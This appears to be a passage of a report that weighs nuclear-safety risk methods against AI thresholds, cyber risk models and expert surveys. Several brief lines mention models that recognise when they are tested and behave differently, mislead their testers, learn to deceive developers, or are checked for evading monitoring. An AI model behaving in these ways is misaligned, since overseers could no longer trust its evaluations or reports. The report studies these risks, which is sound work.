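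Most US risk models replace β with a set of *alpha factors*, because a shared cause may disable two pumps out of three rather than all of them. Each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that disable a given number of components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of 1.07 percent for two motor-driven pumps failing to start together. β is a fraction of pump failures rather than events, and each joint event includes two pump failures, so β for a pair is about 2 percent. If each pump failed once in 100 demands, both would fail together about once in 3,200 demands.

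The value depends heavily on the cause of the failure. For pump failures caused by the environment, such as heat or debris, it is 3.47 percent. Analysts also use different starting values for different types of component, then add data for the particular equipment. The starting values for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are about two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 percent lower.

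Shared failures have become rarer, which makes their rate harder to estimate. US plants had 32.8 per year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 per year in 2017–2020. "Complete" failures, which disable every component in a group, fell from five per year to two in the last four years of the data. A count that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one-eighth to 3.6 times the observed rate.

The records also mostly cover similar components doing the same job at one reactor. The laboratory is only now planning a limited study of failures shared between reactors at the same site. Analysts have to model a flood that disables several levels of protection as a separate event, because no value of β for pumps can account for it.

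### Fukushima

The earthquake of March 2011 cut all six power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The operating reactors shut down and their emergency cooling started, so the plant had largely withstood the shaking. Then the tsunami disabled all but one of the on-site emergency sources of alternating current and left the plant unable to release heat into the sea. It also knocked out nearly all the electrical systems, including some of the batteries, and eventually the instruments failed too.

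The exception was a diesel generator at Unit 6. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had destroyed, and operators used it to keep Units 5 and 6 cool.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that the first four levels had "no independent effectiveness". It blamed the layout of the plant, the lack of reliable flood defenses, and an inadequate design basis that later safety reviews had not corrected. The earthquake and tsunami also weakened the fifth level by damaging the equipment and communications that emergency teams needed outside the plant.

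More equipment of the same kind would not have helped much. Suppose a plant keeps all its emergency generators in the basement, and a flood that cuts the grid and fills the basement comes once in 1,000 years (an invented figure). The plant loses all its power at least once in 1,000 years, whether it has two generators or ten. Moving one generator uphill would reduce the risk more than adding eight to the basement.

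After the accident, the agency therefore advised regulators to check each hazard against every level of protection and look for *cliff edges*, where a slightly larger event does far more damage, as when water rises just above a wall. The agency expects extra margin where estimates of extreme natural events are very uncertain. It also wants equipment for severe accidents not to depend on anything that could already have failed at the first three levels.

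### Three Mile Island

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the last physical barrier held after the earlier ones failed. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply for eight minutes. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to think it had closed. They also thought the cooling system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

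A single misunderstanding by the operators undermined both the detection of the leak and the emergency cooling, which are nominally separate levels of protection. The strength of the concrete containment building did not depend on the operators' understanding, and it held even when hydrogen burned inside. Very little radioactive material reached the public, and much of what did escape bypassed the containment through piping that led to a neighboring building.

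This is only one accident, but it is good evidence for the structuralist demand for a strong containment regardless of the estimated odds. The containments at Fukushima were smaller and needed cooling or venting to survive a long accident. The flood had knocked out most of the power for cooling and venting, so those containments were much less independent of the earlier levels of protection.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

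Identical copies of a program contain identical faults, so running three copies gives no protection against them. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write different programs for the same task, and the system accepts the majority answer. The usual calculation of the benefit assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

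Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

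Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong.

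Voting among three programs still reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 700 per million for one program and 40 per million for three programs voting, an improvement of about 18 times. With the same individual rates and independent failures, three programs voting would have failed about once per million, an improvement of more than 600 times.

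The published counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs per million. That is roughly 2 percent of one program's failures, close to the figure for pumps. This small overlap caused a large error in the calculation because reliable programs that fail independently would very rarely fail together. The more reliable the individual protections are, the more the result depends on β.

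Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and some of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. The programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had also made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

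The critics' best reply is a second experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of them tested 20 programs written at four universities. The group used a method close to the critics' own and also rejected independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that designers should not have expected independence, because it is a reasonable assumption for parts that wear out but does not automatically carry over to mistakes in design.

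Neither experiment can supply a value of β for other software. Both used student programmers, and the Virginia and California programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. After a later project, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation between faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor method to the software in reactor control systems. The question has become more practical because cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment again with writing many versions of the same program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

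### Which errors a layer can make up for

A layer of protection can compensate for an unmodelled failure only if that failure does not also disable the layer. In the earlier pipe-break example, the emergency cooling failed independently one time in 100, so core damage occurred about once in ten million years. If one break in ten had a cause that also disabled the cooling, breaks would cause core damage about 1.2 times in a million years, or eleven times as often.

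The cause of a break can therefore matter more than its frequency. The NRC staff's criterion was one break in 100,000 years from slow deterioration, and their estimate was one in a million years from equipment falling in an earthquake. If cooling failed one time in 100 after the first kind of break and every time after the second, earthquakes would cause core damage ten times as often as deterioration, despite causing a tenth as many breaks.

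Thresholds for the initial failure alone, like those in DG-1454, are the same whether that failure would disable several levels of protection or leave the others intact. A regulator could require stronger evidence before dropping a failure that would disable several levels, and tolerate a larger error in the estimate when the other levels would remain intact.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency similarly says that designers should not claim "practical elimination" solely because a design meets a probability cut-off. The term means that the design has made an accident with a large release physically impossible or extremely unlikely. The agency adds that designers should still take practicable steps to lower the risk further, and that owners may not use the claim to justify having no emergency plans.

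### How much is enough?

Before Fukushima, regulators sometimes used defense in depth as a reason to leave out a layer of protection. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, writes that US regulators mostly tried to make severe accidents less likely instead of preparing to cope with them. They assumed the existing layers made such accidents too unlikely to require coping measures. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended explicit requirements for accidents beyond the design basis.

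Regulators must still decide when to stop adding layers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had wanted that decision to depend on the uncertainty in the risk estimate. Nourbakhsh, a technical adviser in the committee's office, would also consider the stakes. Regulators could rely on risk calculations where uncertainty and stakes are both low, and would use traditional layers where both are high. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it does not determine how many layers a high-stakes plant needs. The OECD agency does not think defense in depth is enough to determine that number, and treats defense in depth as one input alongside accident analysis and risk assessment.

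In *Enhancement of the Use of Defense-in-Depth and Safety Margin for Decision-Making Purposes*, Ferrante, Fleming and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the layers of protection at an operating American plant with two pressurized-water reactors. For each of 26 initial failures inside the plant, they used the plant's risk model to separate the chance of core damage from the chance that a large early release would follow. This let them see whether the plant relied mainly on preventing an accident or on containing it.

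For 21 of the 26, the chance of a large early release after core damage was below 3.1 in 1,000. Most of that came from leaks already present in the containment, which had a modeled chance of 1.1 in 1,000. The other five had higher chances because they could bypass the containment, for example through a ruptured steam generator tube. Closing those paths would improve the last barrier at this plant more than thickening the walls would.

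By this measure, most of the 26 would meet the standard some commissioners wanted in 1986, that containments fail in fewer than one in 100 severe accidents. But a large early release is a narrower category than containment failure, and these results exclude earthquakes. Ferrante and colleagues note that the strength of the layers varies with the size of the hazard, and that extreme shaking could break a pipe and damage the containment at once.

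They warn against reading the numbers too strictly. Such measurements are useful for finding weak layers and known connections between them, but they come from the same risk model whose errors the layers are supposed to guard against. A model of Fukushima that left out the tsunami would have counted the plant's generators, pumps and batteries as separate protections.

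## Thresholds and expert estimates in AI

Reactor regulators can use a model of the plant to check whether it meets a limit on risk. Nobody has a comparable model of an advanced AI system, so AI rules mostly set thresholds for the computation used to train a system and for what the finished system can do, which are easier to measure than risk. These thresholds work somewhat like design rules, because a developer whose system crosses one takes on extra duties even if nobody has estimated how likely the system is to cause harm.

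### Compute thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The developer must then assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

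The two state laws also describe the harm they are meant to prevent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This description gives a severity but no likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both.

Koessler and colleagues call training computation a very imperfect proxy for risk. They would still use it as a first filter because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability. A model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25 after two years and fall below the American threshold.

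In Europe, critics have complained that the threshold covers too many models. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The European Commission can change the number without new legislation. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

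The American threshold of 10^26 operations has the opposite problem. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than this, and many with far fewer (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. The post called the disclosure bad news for international agreements based on monitoring computation. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26.

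No single computation threshold can separate weak models from strong ones for long. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold to exempt smaller developers, it would also exempt most of the 2026 Claude models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring something closer to ability. *Pretraining loss* shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Developers would agree on a series of limits, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Replying in December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

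| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine measures including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

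### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of 12 published company policies in 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues. The policies are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, one of OpenAI's criteria for its "High" level is that a model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, and the previous version put off deciding on one.

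The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's can be tested in a laboratory, at least in principle. Google DeepMind's is close to a risk threshold without a number, because someone has to estimate how much harm would follow.

Structuralists like fixed rules partly because inspectors can verify compliance, but a loosely worded capability threshold lacks this advantage. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026, after studying internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating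 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

Anterola and colleagues want a numerical threshold here. An auditor would measure AI progress, work out the usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They think this would cover what all three companies mean, despite their different wordings. METR's result suggests that the measurement is possible but rough. If the threshold were twice the old rate, METR's estimate would fall right on it, and the true rate could easily be above or below.

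### Using risk to set the other thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable. This risk threshold could be, for example, a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage. Companies would then use the risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

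One reason to set such limits in advance is that a company can't then decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate. They could also lead companies to spend safety money more consistently, and they leave open which safeguards to use. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless oppose relying on risk thresholds alone, for these reasons:

- estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable;
- the systems have so many uses, good and bad, that the ways to cause harm are hard to list;
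- a company that has to stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates;
- somebody must decide how to weigh benefits, the cost of safeguards, and uncertainty.

They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that last decision. They also say that risk estimates could play a larger part if they become more reliable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is $1 billion a year in additional expected damage from cyberattacks. Analysts estimate that a model able to solve medium-difficulty hacking tasks would add $200 million, and one able to solve hard tasks would add $3 billion. The capability threshold should then be set at hard tasks, and the safeguards for models that reach it must prevent at least two-thirds of the harm. But if the estimates are ten times too low, a model that can solve only medium-difficulty tasks already adds $2 billion, so the threshold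 is too high.

An unreliable risk estimate can therefore also do damage when it is used to set a capability threshold. The advantage of this indirect method is that analysts can make the estimate before a product launch depends on it, and outsiders have time to challenge it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, takes a similar approach. Under the Code, developers of the most advanced models should define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates, and leave a safety margin when judging whether the risk is acceptable. They should also model risk using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code does not define these methods and that specialists do not agree on what they are.

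For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, calculated by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2 percent chance of success and $1 million in damage per success would mean $20 million in expected harm. If AI raised the attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3 percent, expected harm would rise to $45 million, so AI would have added $25 million. They then adjust the figure for how the developer releases the model. Restricting access lowers it, and publishing the model's weights can raise it because users can remove the safeguards.

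They describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions. Their starting total is also very uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. An extra $1 billion a year would be 0.2 percent of the central estimate, far too little to show up in such data.

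### Nine experts on one kind of attack

The most detailed attempt to get the inputs from experts comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage.

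An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so small improvements to each step compound. If an attack has six steps and each works half the time, the attack succeeds 1.6 percent of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 70 percent, the attack succeeds 11.8 percent of the time, or 7.5 times as often. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who overestimates every step's success rate by 20 percent will put the attack's chance of success about three times too high.

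The researchers first estimated the risk without AI from incident data and case studies. They then asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Linking the estimates to test results is the most useful part of the design, because analysts can run the tests on a new model and look up the matching risk estimate without questioning the experts again.

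The human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. A full set of answers meant 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of difficulty), although the researchers skipped factors already close to certain. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth was between them. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop and answered again. The researchers combined the answers in an equally weighted mixture.

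Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI system's assumed ability increased. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

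In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Systems that could solve every problem in both benchmarks would increase it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The study provides better evidence that the method is feasible than that any particular figure is right.

Cybercrime, unlike the severing of coolant pipes, happens often enough to test such estimates. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none of it appears, its makers will know something is wrong. A smaller error, such as a factor of two, could stay hidden for years because nobody knows the current total damage to within a factor of two.

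### Language models as experts

Murray and colleagues had hundreds of estimates to make and few qualified people to make them, so they used simulated experts for the other scenarios. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. One human specialist then checked all the answers for implausible values.

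The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6 percent of the human ones and never more than 15 percent away, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were higher, potentially by more than a factor of ten.

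For two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts estimated less risk with October 2025's AI than without any AI. Their stated reason was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges where the original estimates had been wide and skewed. This overconfidence by the language model can produce an apparent safety benefit on its own, because narrowing a skewed range lowers the mean even if the central estimate stays the same. With a lognormal distribution, for example, reducing the 95th percentile from 30 times the median to three times cuts the mean by a factor of seven.

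Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are supposed to measure. More capable systems may also recognize that they are taking part in a risk assessment, which could bias their answers. Agreement with human experts would not remove this concern, because the humans' accuracy is unknown too. The case for simulated experts is mainly that they are cheap enough to use on thousands of questions, so people can concentrate on the answers that matter most.

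### What the risk models leave out

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 specialists. Several of the paper's authors, including Murray, work for SaferAI, so some of the criticism comes from people who build these models.

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is seldom realistic. For example, an AI system that writes good malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Assuming independence makes the risk look too small, as it does for layers of protection that can fail together. Modeling every connection is impractical, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. SaferAI's model partly addresses this by using estimates of the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did.

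Another weakness is that analysts can model only a few of the ways to cause harm, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous if it exceeds the limit, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough. The workshop's participants thought such estimates were better suited to comparing safeguards. Two models may give different dollar estimates of the damage and still identify the same safeguard as the one that would prevent the most.

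The models also mostly describe one moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting. Nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophes against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Sensitivity tests can help analysts decide where to look for better evidence by showing which inputs affect an estimate most, but they cannot show that the estimate is right.

### Biological weapons

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about the risk of human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent per year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and checks on synthetic DNA orders.

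Koessler and colleagues' method requires numbers like these, which show the risk on both sides of a capability threshold and the effect of safeguards there. Most of the specialists in the study did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. They were badly wrong about how fast AI would improve, but this does not show whether they were also wrong about what would happen once it reached that level.

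The historical record is of little help in estimating biological risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. But by the same arithmetic as for pipes, even 50 years without an epidemic of this kind would only put that bound at about 6 percent a year. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number.

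### Estimates far above the limits

In AI, experts often give probabilities well above what engineers accept, so the conflict between estimates and rules runs the opposite way from the pipe-break case.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the participants saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their own. For each of the 24 risks, those who knew about it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe within five years if organizations took no additional precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With practical, cost-effective precautions,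 that figure dropped to 12 percent, and all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more.

Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Whether that chance is intolerable depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Their definition included more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. Cybercrime already costs five times that financial threshold every year, by the estimate Anterola and colleagues use. A participant could reasonably expect AI to add $100 billion to the world's losses over five years without expecting anything like a million deaths.

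The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and all rated their own specialties. In other research, specialists have given much higher probabilities of extreme events than generalist forecasters with good records. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates for 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

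Estimates of the risk of human extinction are lower than the panel's estimates, but the harm would be far greater. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5 percent for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. A second group, asked about the risk from people's inability to control advanced AI, with no time limit, gave a median of 10 percent. A third group, asked about AI advances in general, also with no time limit, gave a median of 5 percent. The narrower cause can't be more likely than the broader one, so part of the difference between the second and third groups must come from the wording or from who happened to answer.

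Saeri and colleagues report that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of roughly 3 percent for the chance of extinction from AI this century. Generalist forecasters gave about 0.4 percent.

These figures cover different periods, so the last column converts each to the constant yearly rate that would produce it:

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate | Yearly rate |
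| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 272-expert panel, no new precautions | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | 21.5% in five years | 1 in 21 |
| Biology specialists, if AI matches top virologists | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 1.5% per year | 1 in 67 |
| AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tournament's AI specialists | Extinction from AI | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
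| Tournament's generalist forecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.4% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |

Only the last two rows can be compared directly with a limit on individual risk, because they estimate the chance of extinction, which would kill everyone. At one in 2,600 per year, each person's risk is about four times the level that British regulators call unacceptable for a nuclear plant and almost 400 times the level they call broadly acceptable. The generalists' figure is between those two levels.

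The comparison is inexact because the British limits apply to one plant, while the forecasts cover all AI. If five developers shared the specialists' figure equally, each would account for about one in 13,000 per year, slightly below the unacceptable level. The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. If all of the 3 percent fell within one decade, the risk in that decade would be about one in 330 per year.

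However, a limit on individual risk does not account for everyone dying at once. The illustrative limit for the Large Hadron Collider allowed only a 1.5 in ten million chance of disaster. The specialists' 3 percent is 200,000 times higher, and even the generalists' figure is more than 25,000 times higher. AI's potential benefits are much larger than a collider's, which could justify a looser limit, but society would have to decide how much looser.

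The reversal also changes who needs the strongest evidence. Someone who wants to drop the large pipe break has to defend a very small probability, as does someone who claims that advanced AI meets a limit of one in a million per year. A critic who thinks the risk is 3 percent doesn't have to defend such a small probability, although the 3 percent figure is just as untested. That figure would have to be about 400 times too high for the risk to be broadly acceptable by the British standard.

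A reactor owner with a low risk estimate can ask the NRC to relax a particular rule. California and New York have no legal limit on how likely harm from AI can be, so AI researchers with a high risk estimate have no such limit to appeal to in those states.

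## When do these precedents hold for AI?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not assume that its pipe-break estimates hold for every water-cooled reactor. The expert panel had not considered the AP1000 or similar designs, which rely on gravity and other natural forces for emergency cooling. When the agency's staff later rechecked the transition break size, they looked only at reactors licensed under its older process by the end of 2015. The agency left out newer designs because they may have different pipe materials, layouts and operating conditions, any of which could change how often pipes break.

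It did not conclude that they are more dangerous, and it thinks large breaks could be as rare in several of them as in older plants. An applicant can still use the new rule if it shows that its reactor resembles the older ones in materials, operating conditions, pipe layout, inspections and control of aging. The applicant must also justify its own break size, with enough margin that larger breaks from all causes happen no more than once in 100,000 years. Some new designs open large valves after a pipe breaks to lower the pressure quickly, so even a small break drains the system like a larger one. Their owners would have to show that a limit based on break size is acceptable at all.

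In July 2026 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised a similar doubt about design rules. The draft guide DG-1454 treats compliance with the existing licensing regulations as enough to ensure defense in depth. The committee agreed that this was true for large water-cooled reactors, but thought it "not evident" for advanced ones. The requirements on station blackouts and failures to shut down came from experience with water-cooled reactors and address their weaknesses. A reactor with a different coolant may have different weaknesses, so the committee suggested assessing its defense in depth separately.

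The same letter gives an example from draft guidance on choosing reactor sites. The guidance calls for designers to estimate the radiation dose if safety equipment fails widely, and it explains how to treat overheating from lost cooling. In some very small reactors, a runaway chain reaction could be significantly worse than overheating, but the committee found it unclear whether designers had to consider one.

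### What made the pipe-break method defensible

The panel's members could list the ways steel pipes deteriorate, and laboratories could study each one. Even the French surprise was a familiar kind of cracking in an unexpected place. Jackson and colleagues see a crucial difference with general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings where nobody can list all the failures. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, and so have no complete blueprint. Experts can look up how fast a crack grows, but they have no such data on how quickly a model learns to deceive its developers.

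Pipes also crack, thin or leak before they rupture, according to the NRC. Only a few small pipes have ruptured in the cooling systems it reviewed, but inspectors can count these earlier signs of damage, so experts only have to estimate the chance that one leads to a break. Possible equivalents for AI include failed cyberattacks and models misleading their testers. Unlike cracks, however, some models recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently.

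The long operating record limits how wrong the panel could be. It practically rules out a rate of one large break in 1,000 reactor-years, though it can't confirm a rate of one in 100,000. The leading AI models have been in use for only months. For cyberattacks, the useful record may even shrink. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become harder to get as attackers adopt it. Analysts would have no reliable baseline for measuring what AI adds.

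A record is useful only if the future resembles the past, so the method also needs a system that changes slowly. Under the 2026 proposal, an owner who changes the cooling analysis, or finds an error in it, must report to the NRC within 60 days if the calculated cladding temperature shifts by more than 50°F. The same package offers simpler quality-assurance rules only for copies of a plant that have the same safety equipment as the original, although the advisory committee suggested reconsidering that restriction.

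AI models change much faster than expert panels work. The pipe-break panel first met in February 2003, and NRC staff were discussing its results with the advisers 21 months later. Anterola and colleagues report AI models' progress over a similar period on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In August 2024, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, with a smaller computing budget than later models had. By April 2026, the best models averaged 22 steps and sometimes finished the whole attack. A panel that had started with GPT-4o would have delivered its estimates when much more capable models were the main concern.

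Someone must also have the authority to set the threshold. The NRC can refuse an application or demand an inspection. California's law penalizes AI developers for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum standard for all of them. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and the company's policy required extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

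The remaining conditions concern what happens if the estimate is wrong. Emergency cooling must not fail for the same reason as the pipe, and plant owners must be able to cope with breaks above the transition size. The NRC could accept uncertainty about its margin because a mistake would remove only some of the plant's protection. An AI company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

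Strength in some of these conditions can partly make up for weakness in others. Knowledge of the mechanisms, early warnings, a track record and slow change make a risk estimate more reliable, while independent protections and the ability to cope with failures limit the damage if the estimate is wrong. AI developers are short of the conditions that make estimates reliable, so they need more of the protections than reactor owners do.

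### A cyber threshold, step by step

Cyberattacks are the best place to try the pipe-break method on AI, because they happen often and laboratories can test some of the skills involved.

The NRC staff began by choosing a frequency, one in 100,000 per reactor-year. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year in expected additional damage as a reference point for cyberattacks. They take the figure from the California and New York laws, but those laws apply it to a single incident, while most of the damage in the paper's model comes from many small crimes. A regulator would have to decide whether to limit the damage from a single incident or the expected total over a year. It would also need a limit for the whole industry. The NRC staff's figure for pipes was a tenth of an overall benchmark, which covered core damage from all causes. Without an overall limit for AI, ten developers could each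 add $1 billion and meet the limit while together adding $10 billion.

Next, experts would estimate the harm at each level of capability, as the panel estimated break frequencies for each size. SaferAI's cybersecurity specialists have shown that this is possible for one kind of attack. But cyber capability, unlike the size of a break, has several dimensions. Models' ability to find software flaws improves at a different rate from their ability to exploit them. Measured capability also depends on how much computing testers allow, whereas a pipe's diameter is the same however it is measured. When testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), models completed up to 59 percent more of the simulated attack, with no sign of leveling off.

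Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts give these estimates for a publicly available model:

| Full attacks completed in tests | Median added damage per year | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10 million | $300 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $300 million | $9 billion |
| 60% | $2 billion | $60 billion |

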